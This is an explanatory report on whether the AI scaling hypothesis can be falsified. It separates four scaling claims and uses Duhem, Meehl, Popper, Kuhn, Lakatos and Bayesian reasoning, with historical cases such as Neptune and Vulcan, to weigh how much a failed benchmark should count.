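# Can the AI Scaling Hypothesis Be Refuted? Single Tests, Accumulated Anomalies and Decisive Evidence

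## What the scaling claims say

The scaling hypothesis is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep gaining ability as their developers train them with more computation and more data. The modern argument about it dates largely from May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anyone had trained. Sceptics have often replied by pointing to something that a new, larger model could not do. When a large model fails a test that people expected it to pass, the failure may refute the whole hypothesis, one part of it, or only somebody's guess about that test. To decide which, one has to know what the hypothesis claims, and people have defended at least four different claims under that name.

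### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that set how strongly the model's units act on one another. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe training as a loop. The parameters start at random values. The model takes in a stretch of text such as "the cat jumped on the" and predicts what comes next, a formula measures the error, and a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The loop repeats over an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer.

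A model's loss is its average error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. (Some developers report log-perplexity, which is the same quantity.) Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Random guessing scores 8 bits per character. A model that has learned that "e" is more common than "z" scores around 5, one that knows which words exist scores 3 or 4, and at about 2 the sentences start to make sense. Humans score roughly 0.7. Late improvements lower the loss only slightly. For example, a model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right name beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference at once.

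Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a model. Training compute grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days by Gwern's account, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

A power law is a relation of the form y = axᵏ. For example, the area of a square follows a power law with k = 2, so doubling the side quadruples the area. When y is loss and x is compute, k is negative, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report values between −0.07 and −0.35 across vision, language and audio. At −0.07, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 15%, and each further 15% cut requires another tenfold increase in compute.

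All of this concerns pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Much of the next stage, post-training, is now reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for reaching a goal. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Many models also use inference compute, the computation used to produce a response, to write out long reasoning before they answer.

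Developers test the finished model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The newsletter Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025), describes the usual cycle: models soon get nearly everything right on a new benchmark, which is then called "saturated", and researchers write a harder one whose scores nobody can compare with the old ones.

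### From Sutton to Gwern

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known historical argument for scaling. Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps until progress levels off, and eventually a rival approach wins by using far more computation for search and learning. Chess programmers who had encoded human understanding of the game lost out to the massive search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and in speech recognition statistical methods had already beaten hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method wins over decades. He gave no scaling curve or forecast and did not discuss language models.

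Gwern's essay was a response to GPT-3. The model was 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and had trained only to predict the next word, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern had expected returns to fade by around 100 billion parameters. Instead the loss stayed close to the line that researchers had fitted to much smaller models. Gwern drew from this the "strong scaling hypothesis", that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

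Gwern also listed reasons why this might have failed: training might have needed more text than exists, the networks might have needed to be impossibly large, the architecture might have been incapable of abstraction, or a model might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason. A shortage of text would stop the loss from falling, but a model that memorised facts without reasoning could keep lowering its loss for years and still disappoint its users.

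### Four claims under one name

The *loss-scaling claim* is that loss keeps falling with compute along a power law. Kaplan is a natural example of someone who holds it. He led the 2020 study that made these curves famous, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and in December 2026 he still called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Researchers can test the claim by training a series of models with more and more compute, and it would count against the claim if the losses flattened out above the fitted line. A model's failure on a mathematics exam would not count against it, because the claim is only about loss.

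A graph of loss against time doesn't settle the loss-scaling claim either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 and found that the loss of the company's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But the graph plots loss against release date, and loss can fall faster because a company uses more compute or because it finds better training methods, while the loss-scaling claim is only about compute.

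The *capability-scaling claim* is that models gain useful and sometimes new abilities as loss falls. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post that released those figures. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use written reasoning productively. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Open-ended predictions like this lead Rushing and Gomez-Lavin to doubt that anyone could falsify a claim about emerging abilities.

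What bears on this claim is a comparison of models that differ in loss and had similar post-training. Without that second condition the numbers mislead. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reported the figures that Kaplan released, with abilities scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
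|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. This does not contradict the capability-scaling claim, which allows abilities to improve without a fall in loss. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The reasoning models show that ability can also rise while loss stays the same. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 is fairer because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 has lower loss and scores ten points higher, as one would expect from the claim, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

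The *sufficiency claim*, that scaling known methods is enough to reach general intelligence, is much more ambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, restated a version of it in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He calls it the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis and has held it since 2017. It holds that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can scale, and two things that keep the computation numerically stable. Amodei gave a 90% chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

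How easily such a claim can fail depends on what counts as a known method. Amodei's list includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so his version of the claim survived when companies shifted their effort towards reinforcement learning. Anyone who took "scaling" to mean ever larger pretraining runs would have had to revise their claim. Amodei did say he would be wrong if models mastered everything with checkable answers, such as code, but never fully mastered work like planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. A lasting gap of that kind would count against sufficiency. So would an important ability that models still lacked after compute had been multiplied many times, and gained only through a new kind of method. A single failed test is weaker evidence, because the next larger model may pass.

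Many who deny that scaling is sufficient accept that it brings gains. Transformer's article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) cites Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't expect scaling language models alone to produce human-level AI. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the age of scaling has given way to another age of research, "just with big computers". The article also found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

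Sutton is one of the doubters, although some people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of large language models. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called it an open question whether language models are an example of the lesson. They use massive computation, but they also take in a great deal of human knowledge from text people have written. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

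The *trend claim* is that some measure of AI ability keeps rising at a stated rate over time. It does not specify a cause. Its best-known form comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that each AI model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists these estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last estimate is 1,440 times the first, an increase of between ten and eleven doublings. METR and others have projected the trend forward, and *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Indian Express, 2026) compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace.

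A series of measurements that departs from the projected line, in either direction, is evidence against a trend claim. The measurements have to be precise enough to show the departure, and METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers evidence that progress fell short of the trend on real work inside OpenAI, where the length of task that AI could finish with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections of METR's chart implied. At Anthropic, by contrast, a METR investigation found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). A forecast based on the earlier rate would have underestimated progress there,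 an error that doesn't support scepticism about scaling.

### Two meanings of "strong" and "weak"

Writers on scaling often distinguish a strong hypothesis from a weak one, but they do not all define them the same way. Gwern's strong version is the sufficiency claim. His weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind in 2020, is that general intelligence needs many separate components, rather like the modules of a mammalian brain, and that researchers must still invent each one, although each scales. For Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, "weak" means that loss falls with compute as a power law, and "strong" means that new abilities emerge unpredictably as it falls. Someone who expects larger models to keep developing unpredictable new abilities, but thinks general intelligence needs a new idea, would therefore accept their strong hypothesis and reject Gwern's. The rest of this report uses the four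 names above instead of either pair.

Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. Suppose that language models fail to reach general intelligence, and that a laboratory achieves it in 2030 with a learning algorithm not yet invented. The sufficiency claim would be false, but loss could still have followed its power law throughout, lower loss could have brought new abilities, and METR's trend line could have kept rising at the same rate through the change of method.

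According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, as Transformer reported in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). METR's task lengths rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours despite the flat loss, so the flat loss did not mean that AI progress had ended.

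## Why one failed test does not settle a large theory

A bad test result can leave open whether a scaling claim is false, even when everyone agrees which claim is being tested. Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with ten times the compute of its predecessor. The loss falls as expected, but the new model does no better than the old one on a benchmark of 500 scheduling puzzles. A sceptic says this refutes the capability-scaling claim, that models gain useful abilities as loss falls. A defender answers that the puzzles contain mistakes, or that the token limit was too low for the model to work them out. Philosophers of science have argued for over a century about when such a defence is acceptable.

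### The Duhem problem

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists cannot test a theory by itself. To get from the theory to a prediction they need auxiliary assumptions, for example that their instruments work. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, contrast two forms of argument. In the simple form, a theory T predicts an observation O:

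- If T is true, O will occur. O does not occur. So T is false.

In Duhem's form, the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ:

- If T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, O will occur. O does not occur. So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

Both arguments are valid, but the conclusion of Duhem's is much weaker, because it leaves open which statement is the false one.

Imre Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* gives a toy example. A theory holds that a thread breaks when its load exceeds its tensile strength, but a thread with a strength of one pound holds a two-pound weight without breaking. Perhaps a magnet in the ceiling held the weight up, or the thread was damp, which made it stronger. The scales may have been wrong, or the laboratory assistants may have misreported what they saw. Or someone may announce that this was a "superthread", and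 that superthreads never break. Each of these explanations removes the contradiction. One can look for a magnet or dry the thread, but one can't test the superthread explanation, because "superthread" is only a new name for a thread that didn't break.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, writing that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough of one's other beliefs. Lakatos separated a weak and a strong reading of this claim. On the weak reading, no experiment can test one narrow part of a theory in isolation, and there are always many ways to restore consistency. Lakatos thought this was trivially true. On the strong reading, there is also no rational way to choose among the repairs, so nobody could learn anything from a failed benchmark. Lakatos rejected this reading, and Duhem seems to have rejected it too, since he trusted scientists' good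 judgement to make the choice. If only the weak reading is right, researchers can still learn from a failed benchmark by finding out which assumption failed.

### Meehl's formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote the problem out as a formula. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, gives it roughly as follows:

(T and A₁ and A₂ and Cₚ and Cₙ) → (if O₁, then O₂)

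T is the theory being tested, and the As are auxiliary theories. Cₚ is the assumption that other things are equal, and Cₙ is the assumption that the experimenters set up the conditions as they reported. Together they imply that whenever one event (O₁) happens, another (O₂) will too. If O₁ happens without O₂, at least one of T, the As, Cₚ and Cₙ is false. The companion paper *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) splits the auxiliary theories into those about the subject matter, Aₜ, and those about the instruments, Aᵢ.

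Meehl's example is a study of whether stress affects introverts' and extraverts' need for company differently. The experimenter tries to make students anxious by telling them that they got an F on an exam. The students then tell stories about a set of pictures, and the experimenter scores the stories for signs of wanting company. The study could fail even if the theory is correct, because it also assumes that the stories measure wanting company and that the false grade causes anxiety. The stories may be a poor measure, and a strong student may react to the grade with anger while a weak one shrugs it off. Meehl considered such auxiliary assumptions about as doubtful as the theory under test. Even if five independent assumptions are each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 59%.

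The same form applies to the scheduling benchmark, where O₁ is that a model with lower loss takes the test and O₂ is that it scores higher than its predecessor.

| Part of the formula | In the scheduling example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| T, the theory | Models gain useful abilities as loss falls | Lower loss has stopped bringing new abilities |
| Aₜ, theoretical auxiliary | Scheduling is one of the abilities that this fall in loss should improve | Scheduling improves only at a still lower loss |
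| Aᵢ, instruments | The puzzles measure scheduling and the scoring program marks them correctly | The answer key has errors, or the program rejects correct answers in an unusual format |
| Cₚ, other things equal | No other difference between the models pulls the new one's score down | The old model had seen the puzzles in training, or post-training taught the new one to answer too briefly |
| Cₙ, conditions | The testers ran both models as they reported | A length limit cut off the new model's reasoning |

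The theoretical auxiliary is the easiest to overlook. The capability-scaling claim doesn't cover scheduling, so somebody had to add a premise about it, probably without writing it down. Meehl lists this problem first among ten reasons why psychologists' test results are so hard to interpret. Researchers fill gaps in their reasoning with steps that seem obvious, and the looser the reasoning, the less a failed prediction counts against the theory.

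AI researchers can check many of these alternatives more easily than psychologists can. They can correct the answer key, raise the length limit, write fresh puzzles and run both models again, perhaps within days. If the new model still does no better, it becomes more likely that either T or the premise that scheduling should have improved is false. Defenders of T can use Duhem's point to identify what to check, but they haven't answered the sceptic unless they do the checks.

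Sceptics depend on auxiliary assumptions too. Suppose a sceptic predicts that no larger model will solve the puzzles, and the next model solves them. The sceptic can say that the answers had leaked into the training data. That is a claim about the test, and fresh puzzles would help check it too.

### Popper's rules

Karl Popper is the philosopher most associated with the idea that scientific theories must be open to refutation. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, explain the logical asymmetry behind this idea. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but a single white one contradicts it. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. This property of the theory does not depend on whether anyone has made the observation or how scientists would respond to it.

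Popper knew about Duhem's problem. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, quotes him as writing that nobody can ever produce a conclusive disproof of a theory. Popper also asked for a reproducible effect, rather than one stray result, before counting a theory as refuted. Buchholz and Raidl note that he did not spell out what makes an effect reproducible.

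He answered that scientists can adopt rules against evasion, since logic alone does not prevent it. They should say in advance which results would make them give the theory up. They should not discard inconvenient observations at will, because any system can survive that way. And when they add an assumption to save a theory, the repaired theory should rule out at least as much as the old one did, which is not the case with the superthread.

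Popper's favourite example was the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity, in which astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight during an eclipse. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose*, he admired the risk Einstein took, because the theory would have been "simply refuted" if the effect had been definitely absent. But one of the three telescopes gave a deflection close to what Newton's theory implied. The astronomers blamed the instrument, in Meehl's terms, and discounted the result on the grounds that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror.

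Sweeping claims about AI differ a lot in how much they rule out. "No language model will ever do X" is like the claim about ravens, since one clear success contradicts it. The loss-scaling claim is also quite open to refutation, because a fitted curve predicts a specific loss for each amount of compute. The capability-scaling claim describes a tendency, and Buchholz and Raidl point out that Popper's account does not directly extend to probabilistic hypotheses. A model that fails to improve at scheduling does not strictly contradict a tendency, even if every auxiliary assumption is true. The sceptics' claim that deep learning is hitting a wall is just as hard to refute, unless they say which measure will stop rising and by when.

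### Kuhn on anomalies and crises

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists don't and can't behave as Popper recommended. Every theory has anomalies, results that conflict with what it and its auxiliary assumptions predict. If any anomaly were a reason to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject every theory all the time. In ordinary periods they treat anomalies as puzzles to solve within the theory, and they blame a failure to solve one on the scientist rather than the theory.

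Some anomalies lead to what Kuhn called a crisis. An anomaly is more likely to do so if it touches a basic principle of the theory, if it hinders practical work that people need done, or if the best researchers in the field have long failed to resolve it. Even then, in his account, scientists abandon the old theory only when they have another to replace it.

Lakatos agreed with Kuhn that anomalies are everywhere but thought Kuhn had left out the most important thing, a standard for telling whether a crisis is justified. A crisis in Kuhn's sense is a state of mind among scientists, which Lakatos compared to a contagious panic. If many AI researchers lost faith in scaling within a few months, that would show a crisis of confidence, but they would still have to check the measurements to find out whether it was justified.

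### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Lakatos tried to supply the missing standard. He judged research programmes, each a series of theories built around the same central ideas, which he called the *hard core*. The hard core of Newton's programme was the laws of motion and gravity. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, such as how many planets there are and how telescopes work, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers in the programme keep the core and change something in the belt.

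Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unknown planet is pulling on it and works out where to look. Nobody finds one, even with a bigger telescope. The Newtonian then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and asks for a satellite to detect it. The satellite finds no cloud, so the Newtonian suggests that the theory behind its instruments may be wrong.

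Lakatos thought that this scientist might be doing excellent work, because each new assumption predicts something that nobody had thought to look for. He called a programme *progressive* if every revision adds new predictions, even if these come true only now and then. He called it *degenerating* if the revisions are ad hoc defences, which only explain away past failures.

He also held that scientists should not discard a theory until they have a better one, which predicts more and has had some of its extra predictions confirmed. Both Descartes's and Newton's theories of planetary motion faced known counterexamples when Newton's replaced Descartes's, so counterexamples alone cannot have decided between them. For the same reason, scientists often recognise an experiment as crucial only years later. In 1802 Thomas Young declared that his double-slit experiment had settled the dispute between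 the wave and particle theories of light. Other physicists agreed much later, after Augustin-Jean Fresnel had developed the wave theory and supporters of the particle theory could not match its progress.

This rule makes more sense as advice about what to work on than about what to believe. A laboratory that gives up scaling needs a rival programme to run on its computers, such as building the systems that Sutton expects to learn from their own experience. But someone who only wants to know whether scaling will lead to general intelligence can doubt the sufficiency claim because progress on some important ability has stopped, even if they have no idea what would work better.

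### Neptune and Vulcan

The same kind of rescue had very different results for two real planets, Uranus and Mercury. By the 1840s Uranus had drifted from the path calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet had to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, searched near Le Verrier's position and found Neptune within one degree of it. Astronomers had kept Newton's laws and given up the assumption that they knew of every large body affecting Uranus, and from the new assumption they could predict where to look for the missing one.

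Mercury was also a problem. The point where its orbit comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and in 1859 Le Verrier reported that it was moving about 38 arcseconds per century faster than the known planets could explain. (The modern figure is 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing such a planet cross the sun, and it was soon called Vulcan. Le Verrier later calculated that Vulcan might cross again in March 1877, but observers saw nothing. Searches during eclipses did not find it either. Other astronomers suggested a cloud of dust near the sun, or a tiny change to Newton's inverse-square law. In November 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity, without adding a planet or adjusting the theory to fit.

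Vulcan was a good proposal in 1859. It had the same form as the proposal of Neptune, it came from Le Verrier, who had been right about Neptune, and it gave observers a place to look. By Lakatos's standard both proposals added predictions, but observers found only Neptune. Nobody could have foreseen this from Le Verrier's reasoning. Defending Vulcan became bad science gradually, as one search after another failed. These failures did not make scientists abandon Newton's theory. Lakatos wrote that even if Mercury's orbit refuted it, only Einstein's theory made scientists reject it, and that took more than half a century.

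A defender of the new model in the scheduling example might say that it can solve the puzzles but needs better elicitation, meaning better prompts, tools or more time. This explanation could be confirmed, as Neptune was, or fail, as Vulcan did. To make it testable, the defender has to name beforehand the conditions under which the score will rise. If the score does not rise under those conditions, and the defender responds each time by asking for another kind of prompt, the defence starts to look like the later searches for Vulcan.

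### How long a defender may wait

The standard objection to Lakatos is that he set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, so its defenders can always ask for more time. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend asked why, if scientists may wait for a struggling programme to recover, they should not wait a little longer.

A case that Lakatos liked shows why a time limit would be hard to set. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight was measured at 35.5. Prout's followers said that the samples were impure and kept inventing better methods of purification, but the result stayed the same. In 1860 Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. In the 1880s William Crookes proposed new theories of how to separate the elements, but they were wrong. Ernest Rutherford's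 school found the mistaken assumption only after 1910, long after a fifty-year deadline would have passed. Chemists had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements, but ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two forms, with weights close to 35 and 37, that behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

Lakatos replied to Feyerabend that he was offering a way to judge a programme's record, not a rule for when to quit. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must admit that its record is poor and that staying is a gamble. Journals and funders can look at the same record and decline to support the programme. This answers part of the objection. Feyerabend was right that Lakatos's method doesn't tell an individual researcher when to stop, but outsiders can still judge a programme by what it has predicted lately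 and how much of that came true.

In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl argued that a theory should have "money in the bank" before scientists defend it against failed tests, meaning that it has already predicted things that would otherwise be very unlikely. For example, predicting that it will rain next April would count for nothing. Naming the five days on which rain will fall would count for something. Also giving the amounts would count for a great deal, and then even a near miss would support the theory. Hayes (2004), in *Falsification and the protective belt surrounding entity postulating theories*, objected that this amounts to verification under the name of falsification, and wanted psychologists to tighten the link between their theories and their auxiliary assumptions. That recommendation is compatible with Meehl's and is unusually practical in AI, where testers can rerun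 a model under controlled conditions. Others, such as Dorling (1982) in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, have tried to divide the blame numerically, using probability theory to calculate how far a failure should lower confidence in each assumption.

By Meehl's standard, the loss-scaling claim earned credit in 2020, when GPT-3's loss fell close to a line fitted to much smaller models. A forecast that the next model will be "more useful" earns little, because almost everyone already expects that. The credit also applies only to the claim behind the prediction. A long run of accurate loss forecasts is a good reason to look for a mistake when one loss measurement comes out too high. It is a much weaker reason to excuse a failure of the sufficiency claim, because the forecasts were not about general intelligence.

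### Neural networks as a programme in brain science

Some neuroscientists, including Doerig and colleagues, have used Lakatos to defend "neuroconnectionism", the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that changes to an image too small to mislead a person can make a network misidentify it. Doerig and colleagues call such failures "signposts, not roadblocks". They reply that the result shows only that current networks lack whatever makes human vision robust, and that researchers should look for it rather than conclude that such networks are refuted as models of human vision.

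Their hard core is the claim that the best way to understand the brain's computations is to model them in neural networks defined by their architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. Particular models belong to the belt. Their main evidence that the programme is progressive is the history of vision research. Around the early 2010s, researchers compared the brain with networks that passed information in only one direction and learned from millions of labelled photographs. But the brain has feedback connections, and children don't need millions of labels. Researchers then built networks with feedback, which matched the timing of brain activity better. They also built networks that learned without labels, and these matched the brain about as well as the earlier ones or better.

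These repairs answered known objections, but Lakatos's standard also requires new predictions. Doerig and colleagues describe several. Bao and colleagues used a trained network to identify a small set of dimensions along which objects vary. They found that cells in the visual cortex of macaques responded along the same dimensions, including cells in a region whose function had been unknown. Other groups used networks to design images that made particular neurons fire more strongly than any natural image did. Doerig and colleagues also report contrary evidence. As of 2014, the networks that did best on engineering benchmarks also predicted brain activity best. This is no longer true of more recent networks, and by one measure the match with the brain's visual system has steadily worsened.

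Some critics still think that the networks are too complicated to explain anything, and others that they cannot handle symbols as people do. Doerig and colleagues answer the point about symbols partly by citing theorems that neural networks can in principle implement any symbolic system. But if a suitable network can imitate anything, the core rules out very little about the brain, and only specific models make claims that a test could refute. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, argues that a network can predict brain recordings well while having little in common with biological vision, and that the leading models explain almost none of the findings from psychological experiments. To explain those findings, the models would have to reproduce them, and calling each one a signpost would not do that.

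The defence works as well as it does because the core of neuroconnectionism is a judgement about which method is best, and the natural way to judge a method is by what people achieve with it over time. One could treat a company's decision to keep scaling its models the same way. The four scaling claims are different because they are predictions about loss, abilities or the pace of progress. Treating one of them as a hard core and blaming every failed test on the belt doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

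## How much each anomaly should count

After a failed prediction, Duhem's argument leaves a list of suspects and no way to rank them. Since the 1970s some philosophers have ranked them with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. They treat a person's confidence in a statement as a probability between 0 and 1. A convenient form of the rule is:

new odds on the theory = old odds × likelihood ratio

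The odds are the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 0.1 cuts odds of 4 to 1 down to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 0.29.

### Sharing the blame for one failure

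In the earlier example of the scheduling puzzles, a new model with lower loss did no better than the old one. The theory here is a strict version of the capability-scaling claim, on which every model with lower loss gets better at scheduling, and the auxiliary assumption is that the test is sound. Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 0.8 and the auxiliary 0.6, and thinks the two are independent. The bad score is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

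| Theory | Test | Probability before | Chance of the bad score | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Faulty | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| False | Sound | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| False | Faulty | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each by 0.26 gives the last column. The theory is now true only in the second row, so its probability has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.62. The test is sound only in the third row, so the auxiliary's probability has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.23. The auxiliary started with the lower probability and has fallen further.

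Checking the test would move the theory's probability from 0.62 to either 0 or 0.8. If the puzzles and the marking are sound, only the third row is left and the theory is false. If the test is faulty, the second and fourth rows are left, and the probability returns to 0.16/0.20, or exactly 0.8.

The philosopher Michael Strevens published a general formula for this kind of case in 2001. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses it to study how people hold on to beliefs. Written with T for the theory, A for the auxiliary and E for the anomaly, it is:

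P(T given E) = P(T) × (1 − P(A given T)) / (1 − P(A given T) × P(T))

With a prior probability of 0.8 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, the calculation again gives 0.62. If the testers had already checked the puzzles thoroughly, raising the auxiliary's probability to 0.95, the same bad score would lower the theory's probability to 0.17. A defender can therefore blame the test only to the extent that there was already reason to doubt it.

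Psychologists often treat it as a bias when someone keeps a belief despite contrary evidence. Gershman argues that this can be correct reasoning if the belief had strong support and the auxiliary assumption had little. The calculation doesn't treat ad hoc assumptions as a separate category. Gershman uses the term for any assumption that was improbable beforehand but makes the anomaly very likely, which describes the proposal of Neptune as well as that of Vulcan.

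### The moon's acceleration

This approach became known through an example in a 1979 paper by Jon Dorling. Astronomers in the eighteenth century had found that the moon was gradually speeding up. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the acceleration from Newton's theory, and his result seemed to match the observations. In 1853 John Couch Adams showed that Laplace's calculation was incomplete and that the full version explained only about three-fifths of the effect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that tidal friction was too weak to matter. The tides slow the earth's rotation and so lengthen the day, which makes the moon seem to speed up when astronomers measure its motion in days.

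*Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) goes through Dorling's calculation. Newton's theory starts with a probability of 0.9, and the assumption that tidal friction is negligible starts with 0.6. The observed acceleration is impossible if both are true. If friction is not negligible, the observation has a probability of 0.05, whether or not Newton was right. If friction is negligible and Newton was wrong, the probability is only 0.001. The anomaly lowers the probability of Newton's theory only from 0.9 to 0.897, but it lowers that of the friction assumption from 0.6 to 0.003.

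Newton's theory loses little probability because its rivals could not explain the acceleration either. The probability of the observation is 0.020 if the theory is true and 0.0206 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 0.97. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of scientists' confidence in rival theories went to ones that would predict an effect of this kind. In 1979 he thought the theory's high starting probability was also important, but in 1982 he found that it mattered much less. With starting probabilities of 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary still falls to 0.067.

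Astronomers had first taken the same observations as a success for Newton, so Dorling could also calculate how much that success would have raised the probabilities. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, the theory would have risen from 0.9 to 0.996 and the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.964. The success would have multiplied the odds on the theory by almost 30, while the failure multiplied them by 0.97. At those rates, it would take more than a hundred such failures, each blamed on a different auxiliary, to cancel one success.

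Dorling said he was attacking the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos and others to refutations, though his result may look like a licence to ignore anomalies. In his account, a scientist can discount a failed prediction only if the theory was already much more likely true than false and no plausible rival explains the result. When the main rival does predict the result, Dorling's formulas reduce to the calculation in the scheduling example, and the theory's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.62. He thought this was the usual situation in the social sciences. For example, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. When they rose, he could not defend his theory by saying that its rivals had also failed to predict the rise.

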